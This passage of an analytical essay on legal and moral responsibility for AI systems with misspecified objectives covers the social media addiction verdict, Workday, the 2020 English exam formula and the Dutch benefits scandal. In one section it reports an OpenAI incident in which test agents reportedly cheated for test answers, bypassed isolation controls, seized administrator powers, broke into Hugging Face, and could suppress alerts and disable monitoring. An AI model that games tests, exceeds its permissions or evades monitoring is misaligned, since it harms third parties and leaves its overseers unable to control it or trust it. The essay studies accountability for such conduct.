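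The companies blamed other causes, citing abuse at home that appeared in her medical records and noting that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. YouTube argued that it is closer to television than to social media, and that she had watched its short videos for an average of about a minute a day. But her lawyers only had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that social media was the only cause or even the main one. This standard matters for misspecified objectives in general, because the harm they do is usually mixed with harm from other sources.

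After more than 40 hours of deliberation, ten of the twelve jurors sided with Kaley, one more than the law required. They found that both companies knew their services were dangerous for minors, or likely to be, and had failed to warn of the danger. They awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. They also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from YouTube.

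At the trial, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the objective itself by asking why people would keep using a product if they were not having a good experience. His argument treats engagement as a proxy for enjoyment, on the grounds that people return to what they enjoy. That may be roughly true of most users, but it is false for anyone who uses a service compulsively. That person's use rises as they become worse off, so engagement ranks the worse outcome above the better one. The jury also saw an internal Meta memo about 11-year-olds, who were two years under Instagram's minimum age. According to the memo, they were four times more likely to return to Instagram than to rival apps, which counts as a success when the measure is engagement.

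Whether engagement was a misspecified objective depends on what the companies wanted. If they wanted contented users, they chose a poor measure. If they wanted advertising revenue, which grows with the time people spend on their services, engagement suited that goal and was misspecified only in the wider sense that it left out something that mattered to the children.

In *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), EPIC, a US privacy campaign group, compares the platforms to a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails to deploy. It argues that all of these are products whose makers should answer for them. The comparison supports that conclusion but misses what was unusual about the case. Unlike a charger that malfunctions and catches fire, a feed that holds a child's attention all day is doing what its makers built it to do.

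The verdict is also of limited use as a guide to honest mistakes. The jury found that the companies knew of the danger, so it did not have to decide what a firm owes when it chooses a plausible objective in good faith and only later learns of the harm. Such a firm could still be found negligent if it should have known of the danger, but punitive damages would almost certainly not apply.

### After the verdict

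Meta and YouTube asked for a new trial, or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict (*Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies filed notices of appeal in July. Their lawyers had questioned throughout the trial whether the evidence intruded on the protection for content (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). News coverage up to early December mentions no decision on the appeals.

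A higher court may find the line between design and content hard to draw for AI. An endless feed works the same way whatever it contains, but a recommendation system trained to raise viewing time works by choosing particular videos for particular people. A company can therefore argue that the videos did the harm, while a plaintiff can argue that the system chose them because of its objective. Kaley's lawyers avoided much of this difficulty by concentrating on features like autoplay, but someone who sued over the ranking system alone would face it directly. The problem is specific to platforms, since traffic controllers and hospital risk scores don't carry content that users post.

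A second Los Angeles case, which two teenagers brought against the same four companies, might have shown whether another jury agreed. All four settled before trial, which pays the plaintiffs but does not test the legal theory. TikTok and YouTube settled early, and Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports that Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November. TikTok and Snap had also settled with Kaley before her trial.

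Kaley's $6 million award is trivial for companies worth trillions, but hers was a test case for about 2,000 others, and the same award in each would total $12 billion. States have also obtained much larger sums without relying on injury to any one person. The day before Kaley's verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for children. Meta reached a settlement in August. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, call it a landmark and think it may have encouraged state attorneys general to pursue other technology companies.

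### A test score as an objective

A test score is also a proxy. AI companies can't measure a model's capability directly, so they count the tasks it completes. If the model can get the answers without solving the tasks, cheating raises its score as much as solving them would, and a model that cheats successfully scores higher than one that tries properly and fails.

This happened on a large scale in the OpenAI security test that Hilbert discusses. In July 2026, the AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were after the answers to the test. Hilbert describes one agent working for four and a half days, while California's legal complaint describes about 700 agents and roughly two and a half days.

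The critics Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) compiled the fullest list of OpenAI's decisions in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, largely from OpenAI's own disclosures. The list also includes OpenAI's public announcement, which Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, dates to 21 July.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI learned | What OpenAI did |
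|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent was posting on a message board and had reached the internet against the rules | Took no action to shut it down |
| 27 June | An alert led researchers to agents that were using an internal tool to talk to one another | Staff advised that the test run did not have to stop |
| 5–7 July | A second alert showed that agents had gained an administrator's powers over that tool | Made partial fixes, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
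| 19–23 July | A further alert, then confirmation that its own models had entered Hugging Face | Announced the incident on 21 July and shut down the research models on 23 July |
| 25–29 July | One version of a model was still running on 29 July | Had stopped training and running the models on 25 July, apart from the version it had missed |

The intrusion took place from 10 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. By then about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the internal tool.

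Some of these decisions are harder to defend than others. In May the company had seen agents break some rules, which a reasonable person might have taken for a nuisance. Restarting the tests on 7 July was much worse. OpenAI had learned two days earlier that its agents had taken control of one of its own systems, and it let them continue after only partial fixes. By then the company did not need a theory of what its objective left out, because it could see how the agents were pursuing that objective. The agents entered Hugging Face three days after the restart.

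The public record is thin, however. Nguyen and colleagues point out that almost everything known about the incident comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and one report by the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research. That report did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went or how good OpenAI's investigation was.

### "Rogue" agents and management decisions

OpenAI's account attributes most of what happened to the models. Its 26 August report acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The company promised better-isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. It also said no customer data had been affected. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, though the two companies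 may have been talking about different customers. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, later described OpenAI's work as an effort to understand "misaligned model activity" and said every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge.

Nguyen and colleagues object to this vocabulary. They argue that if people call the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned", investigators will ask why the models behaved as they did, which is a new and difficult scientific question. They think investigators should instead ask why managers ignored warnings, an ordinary question that regulators have put to companies for a century. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards. They note that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of this work, and they see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. They also find it telling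 that OpenAI fired three researchers who had warned about its internal processes.

They are right that the word "rogue" draws attention away from the decision of 7 July. But they claim too much when they write that a model's outputs are simply the result of human processes and decisions. People did build the models and set the goals, but nobody at OpenAI decided that the agents should enter Hugging Face, and an investigator who wants to prevent this from happening again needs to know why the agents did it. The same objection applies to Hilbert's claim that the chain of human intent never breaks.

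Misalignment can also be part of the case against the company. According to Boone, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI developed models that fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks and try to deceive the people monitoring them. If the company knew this, the models' behaviour is a reason to blame it, much as a dog's known habit of biting is a reason to blame an owner who leaves the gate open. Pusateri's reply has a similar weakness, because if every major laboratory has identified the challenge, none can easily call it unforeseeable.

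Bonta's complaint also mentions OpenAI's later reports that AI agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that more capable models are harder to supervise. This complicates the argument that firms should be held responsible because they can monitor and stop their systems. If a model can disable monitoring, the company sees less of what it does than an outsider would assume. But a company that has published this finding knows how limited its oversight is, and its managers can be asked to justify running the model anyway.

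### Investigations and lawsuits

Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by the Federal Trade Commission, a US Senate subcommittee and a group of states. Alabama, California, Florida and Montana have opened their own. In California, which went furthest, Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritises growth" and rapid development over safety.

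California's suit against OpenAI's company and its parent foundation rests on two broad laws. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a *public nuisance*, an interference with rights that a community shares. The California Attorney General's Office says in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's experiments. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting misled customers would produce a far larger sum, but the court orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

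A private lawsuit had come first. On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which does not represent Hugging Face, sued OpenAI in San Francisco with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. Lotz (2026) explains in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST sued under the law on unfair business practices, claiming that responding to the incident had diverted its work and resources. It wants an injunction that would stop OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, or causing such access. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by disabling its agents' safeguards and giving them tasks they could not solve as intended. If the second allegation is true, the agents could have raised their scores on those tasks only by cheating.

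OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). News coverage up to early December mentions no ruling.

The hardest part of LASST's case is showing that OpenAI "knowingly" gained access without permission, as the computer crime law requires. LASST argues either that the agents themselves knew, or that OpenAI's staff knew or chose not to look. To accept the first argument, a court would have to treat a machine's knowledge as the company's, and Nguyen and colleagues, who also want OpenAI held to account, deny that a model has any knowledge of its own. The second argument fits the dated decisions better. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control. But knowing that agents have broken into one of the company's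 own systems is different from knowing that they will break into somebody else's, and the court would have to decide how specific the knowledge must be.

### No defense of autonomy

LASST also relies on California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes its central rule. If a plaintiff alleges harm by an AI system, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The rule therefore covers both developers and deployers.

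The statute defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs, for "explicit or implicit objectives". This wording is useful when an objective is misspecified, because a company can't escape the rule by saying the system pursued a goal nobody had written down.

But the law removes one defense without creating a new kind of liability, so a plaintiff still has to prove negligence or some other wrong. The statute also expressly lets defendants present other defenses, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. In the invented city, the operating company could not defend itself in a California court by saying that the controller had decided by itself to move traffic to South. It could still argue that it could not have predicted the move, or that the developer's tests were to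 blame.

Courts will have to decide how to separate the forbidden argument from the permitted ones. A company can no longer argue in its defense that the agents acted on their own, but it can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable because nobody could have predicted what the agents would do. The reason nobody could predict it may be that the agents acted on their own. The law will make the most difference when a company did foresee trouble and still wants to call the machine an independent actor. The law also doesn't help prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

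### Suppliers as the agents of their customers

Lawyers use "agent" in an older sense, for someone who acts on another's behalf. A company is normally liable for what its human agents do within their authority. The law treats AI agents as tools of the people who use them, not as agents in this sense. But the company that supplies the software can be an agent in the legal sense, which gives people a way to bring claims against a supplier they have never dealt with.

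The leading example is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through it and been rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, under federal laws against discrimination based on race, age and disability.

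Those laws mostly bind employers, and Mobley was not applying to work for Workday. But the laws count an employer's agents as employers. In July 2024 the federal judge Rita Lin held that this could cover Workday if employers had delegated to it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting candidates. According to Mobley, the software took part in the decision by recommending some people and rejecting others, rather than only applying the employers' criteria. Lin saw no reason to treat this work differently because a program did it instead of a person.

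Her first ruling was limited. On a motion to dismiss, she had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true, and she found only that they were enough for the case to continue. She dismissed his claims that Workday was an employment agency, a category the same laws cover separately, and that it had discriminated on purpose, but allowed his claim that the software had discriminatory effects to proceed. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, which allowed his lawyers to notify them. Workday had told the court that employers used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. She did not find in either ruling that Workday's software discriminates or that Workday is liable.

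The legal theory would still matter if Mobley lost. It lets a court consider the supplier's conduct when the supplier chose the objective. The claim that survived depends on effects rather than intent, so it suits cases where nobody meant any harm. The theory also has a clear boundary, since a supplier that lets its software reject applicants is taking over part of the employer's job, while one that sells a program for sorting a list by criteria the employer has typed in probably isn't.

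### Deployers who cannot see inside

Many companies use AI systems that they did not build and can't inspect, and it seems unfair to blame a lender or an employer for an objective it never saw. Piernot and Ana Jankov write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that EU law increasingly settles which organisation has to answer for an automated decision, but that organisation often lacks the evidence to explain it. A single decision may involve a software provider, a cloud provider, the maker of the underlying model and several sources of data. The deployer's records commonly show the AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the version of the model, its instructions, the documents it used or the thresholds that shaped the result. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

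This objection doesn't excuse Meta or OpenAI, which ran systems they had built themselves. For other companies, it rules out some kinds of responsibility but not others. A firm that can't reconstruct a decision can't properly explain it to a rejected applicant, but it can still pay compensation and stop using the system. Whether the firm is to blame depends on what it could reasonably have found out.

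A firm that deploys an AI system could often have found out a good deal about flaws in its objective. The harm from a misspecified objective appears in the results, which the firm may be able to measure without examining the system's inner workings. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, exposed the flaw in the spending algorithm by comparing its scores with the hospital's own health records. Before buying a system, a firm can also ask what it predicts and require the supplier by contract to keep records of versions, announce changes and report results for different groups. If the supplier refuses and the firm buys the system anyway, the firm is partly responsible for its own ignorance.

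This is sometimes too much to ask of an employer. It sees how the people it hires perform, but not how those it rejected would have done, so it may never notice that its software turns away good candidates. A small firm may also process too few applicants for a pattern to show, and it has little power to demand records from a large supplier. Workday, with more than a billion rejections passing through its tools, is far better placed to find a pattern. In these cases the reasons for holding firms responsible apply more strongly to the supplier, which chose the objective, earns money from every customer and can see results across all of them. A deployer that made sensible enquiries would then deserve little blame, whatever share of the loss a court assigned to it.

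The operating company in the invented city has a weaker excuse than such a firm, because it could see the harm in its monthly readings without looking inside the controller. But it could not have chosen a better objective without going to the city government.

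## The case for holding governments responsible

In the invented city, the designers, the developer and the operating company could all have asked whether cleaner air in South was worth 4 extra tonnes of pollution citywide, but only the city government had the authority to decide. People who would hold governments responsible start from decisions like this. They argue that governments are responsible as rule-makers, because only they can set limits for every firm at once, and as users, because they run automated systems on people who can't switch to another provider. The argument about users has stronger evidence, since governments have chosen harmful objectives themselves.

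### On whose behalf a system decides

If an AI system can't be morally responsible for its decisions, it must make them on some person's behalf, but it is often unclear whose. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Thoma (2022) calls this the *moral proxy problem*, where a proxy is a representative. The system might act for its individual user, such as the owner of a self-driving car, whom Thoma calls a low-level agent. Or it might act for high-level agents, who control many systems at once, such as designers, the companies that sell the systems, and regulators. She shows that a decision that is good for one kind of agent can be bad for the other.

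Suppose an automated rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But this caution looks unreasonable when somebody has to set one policy for 100 such choices. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average and has a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

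Her second example is a self-driving car that approaches a stumbling pedestrian. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing one person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in their lane to avoid any risk of killing two people. But over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes would kill 200.

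Every life counts equally under both policies, so the objective contains no obvious mistake. The policies differ only in how they treat risk. Engineers normally build systems to get the best average result, and Thoma points out that this implicitly favors the high-level agents. It also makes responsibility harder to share. If a regulator requires cars to change lanes, it seems unfair to blame an owner for deaths the owner would have avoided. Blaming the designers for the 100 extra deaths seems unfair too if cars follow their owners' caution.

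Thoma's examples can support holding governments responsible for such systems, though she doesn't draw that conclusion herself. A regulator can see the 100 extra deaths that no single driver ever sees. A large carmaker can see them too, but only among its own cars, and it answers to its shareholders. Governments can also solve coordination problems. Thoma cites work suggesting that if owners could choose their cars' ethical settings, each might choose a selfish one even though all would prefer that everyone chose a more altruistic one. Making the more altruistic setting mandatory would leave them all better off.

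The drawback is that officials would impose one attitude to risk in matters that states used to leave to individuals, and on which reasonable people disagree. Thoma takes this objection seriously for cars and doesn't choose between the two views. The objection matters much less for the traffic controller, because no driver chooses how the signals work. The controller has no individual user, so it has to act for whoever oversees the whole city.

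### Choosing an objective as a political decision

Even somebody who can see the whole pattern may find that no option is clearly best. Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which two options can matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. A person can settle such a choice for herself, but whoever sets an AI system's objective settles it for everybody the system affects, and those people have different interests and unequal power.

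Dobbe and colleagues say that capturing everything in a model and an objective function is a political choice. More data would not resolve people's disagreements about what matters.

Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected to have ways to object, both while engineers design a system and after it is running. They distinguish *exit*, which means leaving a system, from *voice*, which means trying to change it. People can leave a social media service, though not always easily. South's residents can't avoid the traffic signals without moving house, so they have to rely on voice, usually through elections and public consultations. Dobbe and colleagues say that not building the system should remain an option if people continue to disagree.

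Most of their advice is for developers, whom they ask to set up channels for dissent. But they also say that designers can't do this work alone, and they call for citizens to deliberate on the systems that companies and states build. This is a good argument that elected authorities should make the choice, but a weaker one that they will make it well. If most of the council's supporters live in North, the council might openly choose the total of 90 tonnes, and people in South would still breathe the fumes even though the vote was fair.

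### What a state owes the people it governs

International human rights law requires governments to protect people from abuses by companies as well as by officials. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a state must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuses by businesses through its laws, regulators and courts. The principles are not a treaty, but on this point they restate duties that states already have under human rights treaties. The principles set a higher standard for states with close ties to the business. A city that hires a company to run its traffic signals has to oversee that company and keeps its own human rights duties after it signs the contract.

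A state breaks this duty when it fails to make a reasonable effort, not every time a company hurts somebody. For states, this standard is called due diligence. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave the classic statement of it in *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), a case about a student who disappeared. It held that a state can be responsible for an act it did not commit if it lacked due diligence in preventing the act or responding to it. The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar test to threats to life in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), asking whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk and failed to take reasonable measures. A company's due diligence covers harms connected with its own activities, but a state must also oversee the activities of others.

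Under this standard, a government's responsibility grows with what it knows. After Obermeyer and colleagues published their study in 2019, for example, US health officials had reason to suspect algorithms that predicted spending. Their department's later decision to drop the disparate-impact test is hard to reconcile with that knowledge.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states that ratify it to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. States must also take account of the views of affected people where appropriate, and consider whether to ban some uses. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, states have more freedom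 and may either apply the same duties or deal with the risks in some other way. States may also exempt activities that protect national security.

### Reviewing models before release

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

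A government that examines a model before its public release learns about the model and gains some power to stop the release. Knowledge and control are the main reasons for holding firms responsible, so the government should bear some responsibility too. How much depends on what its reviewers looked for and found. If they found a serious flaw and let the release go ahead without a warning, they would share the blame for the harm that followed. If they searched competently and missed it, they would deserve little blame, though they would still have a duty to act once the flaw became known.

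A review creates responsibility only for the risks it covers. Reviewers who test whether a model can help with cyberattacks learn nothing about whether a hospital will later use it to rank patients by cost. Most of the misspecified objectives that are known to have hurt people were in narrow systems, such as risk scores, which would never come before these reviewers. Outsiders also can't judge a review without knowing what it covered, and in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

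### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government closed schools because of the coronavirus and cancelled that summer's exams in England. Students still needed grades, above all in A levels, the exams taken at about 18 that decide most university places. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson (2020), in *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, gave the exams regulator, Ofqual, what amounted to an objective, which was to keep the distribution of grades similar to previous years as far as possible. Students were to have a right of appeal, but only over whether the process had used the right data and worked correctly, so they could challenge a coding error but not a bad objective.

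The direction seemed reasonable. Teachers supplied the grade they thought each student would have achieved, and they were optimistic. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) reports that teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using teachers' grades unadjusted would have penalised students whose teachers were strict.

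Ofqual's system was a statistical formula, not a machine-learning system that builds its own rules from data. It kept each teacher's ranking of the students in a subject but largely replaced the grades. Apart from adjustments for small classes, it worked like this for each grade:

P = C + r(q − p)

P is the share of this year's students at the school who may receive that grade or a better one. C is the share of the school's earlier students who achieved it. To correct for changes in ability, the formula uses q, the share of this year's students predicted to achieve it based on the exams they took at 16, and p, the same prediction for the earlier students. The last term, r, is the fraction of students whose earlier results were available.

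Suppose 10% of a school's history students in past years got an A or better, and the predictions are 15% for this year's class and 12% for the earlier classes. If everyone's earlier results are available, P is 13%, or about four students in a class of 30. The student the teacher ranked fifth gets a B at best, however good she is. At a school where nobody had ever got an A and the intake had not changed, P would be zero.

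Students received their results on 13 August. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) analysed 457,420 A-level entries by 246,110 candidates. The formula had lowered the teacher's grade in 39% of entries, left it unchanged in 59% and raised it in just over 2%. Most of the changes were of one grade, but 10.3% of candidates, or about 25,000 people, lost three or more grades in total across their subjects. Nationally, the formula lowered more than a quarter of a million results, according to Times Higher Education.

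Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, explained to MPs what had gone wrong. The House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020) records his example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would have a bad day and miss it. The formula had to produce the same number of As, so in effect it denied an A to 200 students without letting them sit the exam. This is another form of Thoma's problem. The number of As was right from the regulator's position, but each of those 200 students lost an A she would probably have earned.

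### Who lost, and who answered for it

Ofqual had expected problems with the grades of very able students at schools with poor past results, and estimated that about 0.2% of young people's grades were affected. It could not tell in advance which grades to correct and relied on appeals. It also knew that its treatment of small classes helped private schools. The formula was too unreliable for classes of fewer than five students, so those students kept their teachers' grades, and private schools have more classes that small. Ofqual (2020) replied, in a written statement from Taylor, that private schools would have had an even larger advantage if nobody had adjusted the grades.

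It is harder to say whether poorer students lost more. The committee's chair cited government figures for grades of C and above, in which the gap between teachers' grades and final ones was 10.42% for poorer students and 8.34% for richer ones. But Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) found that richer students' grades fell by more at the top. Noden and colleagues found no sign that a student's background affected the chance of losing three grades or more, after accounting for schools and subjects. But the formula worked school by school, so an analysis that sets aside differences between schools can't show whether the formula hurt some kinds of school more than others. It is also impossible to know which grades were right, because students didn't take the exams.

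The government abandoned the formula on 17 August and gave each student the higher of the two grades. Stacey (2020) reported in *Letter from Dame Glenys Stacey to Rt Hon Gavin Williamson CBE MP* that the share of A and A* grades was 13 percentage points above earlier years. That solved the students' problem by passing part of it to universities, which had to find places for them, and to the following year's applicants.

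The prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm" (quoted in Camden), but in Taylor's account the formula did exactly what Ofqual intended, and the mistake was to think that the public would ever accept it. Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had first advised holding exams with social distancing, then delaying them, and had offered calculated grades only as a third option. Williamson then cancelled the exams without consulting Ofqual further. Taylor also accepted that Ofqual had designed the formula and could have refused a direction that conflicted with its legal duties, which included maintaining public confidence.

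Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned, and a day later the government removed Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant in the education department. Williamson, who had set the objective, kept his post. BBC News' *Chief education civil servant Jonathan Slater sacked after exams row* (2020) reports that the head of the civil servants' union accused the government of scapegoating officials to protect ministers.

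The charge has some merit. Williamson had an excuse in March, when he had weeks to replace a national exam system in a pandemic. He had much less excuse by 13 August, since Scotland had already withdrawn grades from a similar model after a public outcry. Ofqual had the same warning and knew far more about the formula's weaknesses, so it also deserves a substantial share of the blame. To make responsibility clearer in future cases, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) recommends separating the role of the person who commissions a model, typically a minister, from the role of the officials who develop it.

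### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state helps parents pay for childcare, and about 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated in 2020. In 2013 the tax authority, which pays the benefit, introduced a model to find incorrect applications. Unlike the English formula, the model used machine learning. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning algorithm that scored each application for its risk of being inaccurate. Officials checked the riskiest applications by hand, but the system gave them no reasons for a high score.

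One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and DutchNews' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty's finding that other nationalities received higher scores as a result. The model's objective, predicting inaccurate applications, was also a poor guide to fraud, because an application can be inaccurate when a parent has misread a form. The score did not account for what a wrongful investigation would do to a family.

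The authorities applied the benefit rules on an all-or-nothing basis. Parents who had not paid a small part of the childcare costs, or could not prove they had paid it, might have to return a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Parents whom officials judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence could not repay in affordable instalments. Tens of thousands of people were victims, and households with low incomes or a migrant background suffered disproportionately.

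Heikkila describes one of them, Chermaine Leysner, a mother of three who received a demand for more than €100,000. Over the nine-year ordeal, she became depressed and burned out, and she separated from her children's father. The demand arrived in 2012, the year before the tax authority introduced the model, so the model can't have caused it. Even Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), which answers questions about its report, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

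This makes the case stronger evidence about governments than about algorithms. Parliament passed the law, officials interpreted it harshly, the highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until 2019, and the tax authority chose the model and its inputs. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised lawmakers and judges as well as ministers and officials.

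The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, looked more narrowly at how officials had used nationality. In December 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three practices: keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, using nationality in the risk model from at least March 2016 to October 2018, and using it in the search for organised fraud. It judged the last two discriminatory but, unlike Amnesty, did not call them racial discrimination or ethnic profiling. The fine was a record. According to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing*, the regulator exceeded its usual €1 million limit because the breach was so severe.

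A second fine, of €3.7 million, followed in 2022 over a blacklist on which the tax authority had recorded suspicions of fraud about at least 244,273 people and 30,000 businesses. The blacklist was a database, not an AI system, but officials also consulted it when they drew up risk models. The regulator blamed the tax authority, the department's senior officials and the minister for years of carelessness and negligence.

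Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, asked whose money was involved in the second fine, since one part of the state had fined another. The tax authority's victims are among the taxpayers who fund it. Similarly, in the invented city, if the government compensated South for its €2 million loss out of general taxes and both districts paid equal tax, South's residents would fund half of their own compensation. A fine on a public body may still embarrass its leaders and establish what happened, but it doesn't take away a profit as a fine on a company can.

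The government paid compensation, promising at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Menno Snel, the junior minister in charge of the tax authority, resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, was leading a new cabinet a year later.

Resignations and fines did not quickly repair the organisation. In July 2025 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) found that another of the tax authority's systems, the Risk Analysis Model, had discriminated, including by nationality, and that the tax authority had evaded supervision of it for years. Six similar systems were under investigation, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025). The regulator's letter *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) shows that the tax authority was still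 under intensified supervision in March 2026. A minister can take the blame quickly, but the duty to correct the harm passes to each successor.

### Immunity from suit

Victims often can't sue a government over its decisions, which might seem to make its responsibility meaningless. In the US, the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the federal government for negligence but excludes "discretionary functions", decisions in which officials exercise judgement about public policy.

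Two Supreme Court cases show how this might apply to reviews of AI models. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the court rejected claims over a fire on an airliner that federal officials had certified, because the aviation agency had made a policy choice to check only part of the manufacturers' work. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), it allowed a claim to proceed for an infant who caught polio from a vaccine, because his family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required. The government is therefore more likely to be liable when officials break a specific rule than when they exercise judgement. If a review of AI models is voluntary and has few binding steps, officials have few such rules to break.

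If Dobbe and colleagues are right that choosing an objective is a political decision, it is the kind of decision that a discretionary-function rule protects. An official who deliberately accepted worse air in South to get a lower total would then be harder to sue than one who forgot a compulsory test.

Under English law, a public body is generally liable in negligence where a private person would be, and private people seldom have to protect others from harm by a third party. A government that fails to regulate a company's system is therefore harder to sue than one that injures people with its own system. Courts can cancel an unlawful decision, but they don't award damages merely because it was unlawful. In the Netherlands, prosecutors declined in January 2021 to open a criminal investigation into the benefits scandal, partly because Dutch law shields the state from prosecution.

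Immunity limits liability, but it doesn't remove blame or the duty to put things right. The Dutch government paid its victims through a scheme it set up itself. But such schemes depend on political pressure. England's students got their grades back in four days amid national attention, while Dutch parents, who had received their demands one at a time, waited years.

### Limited expertise

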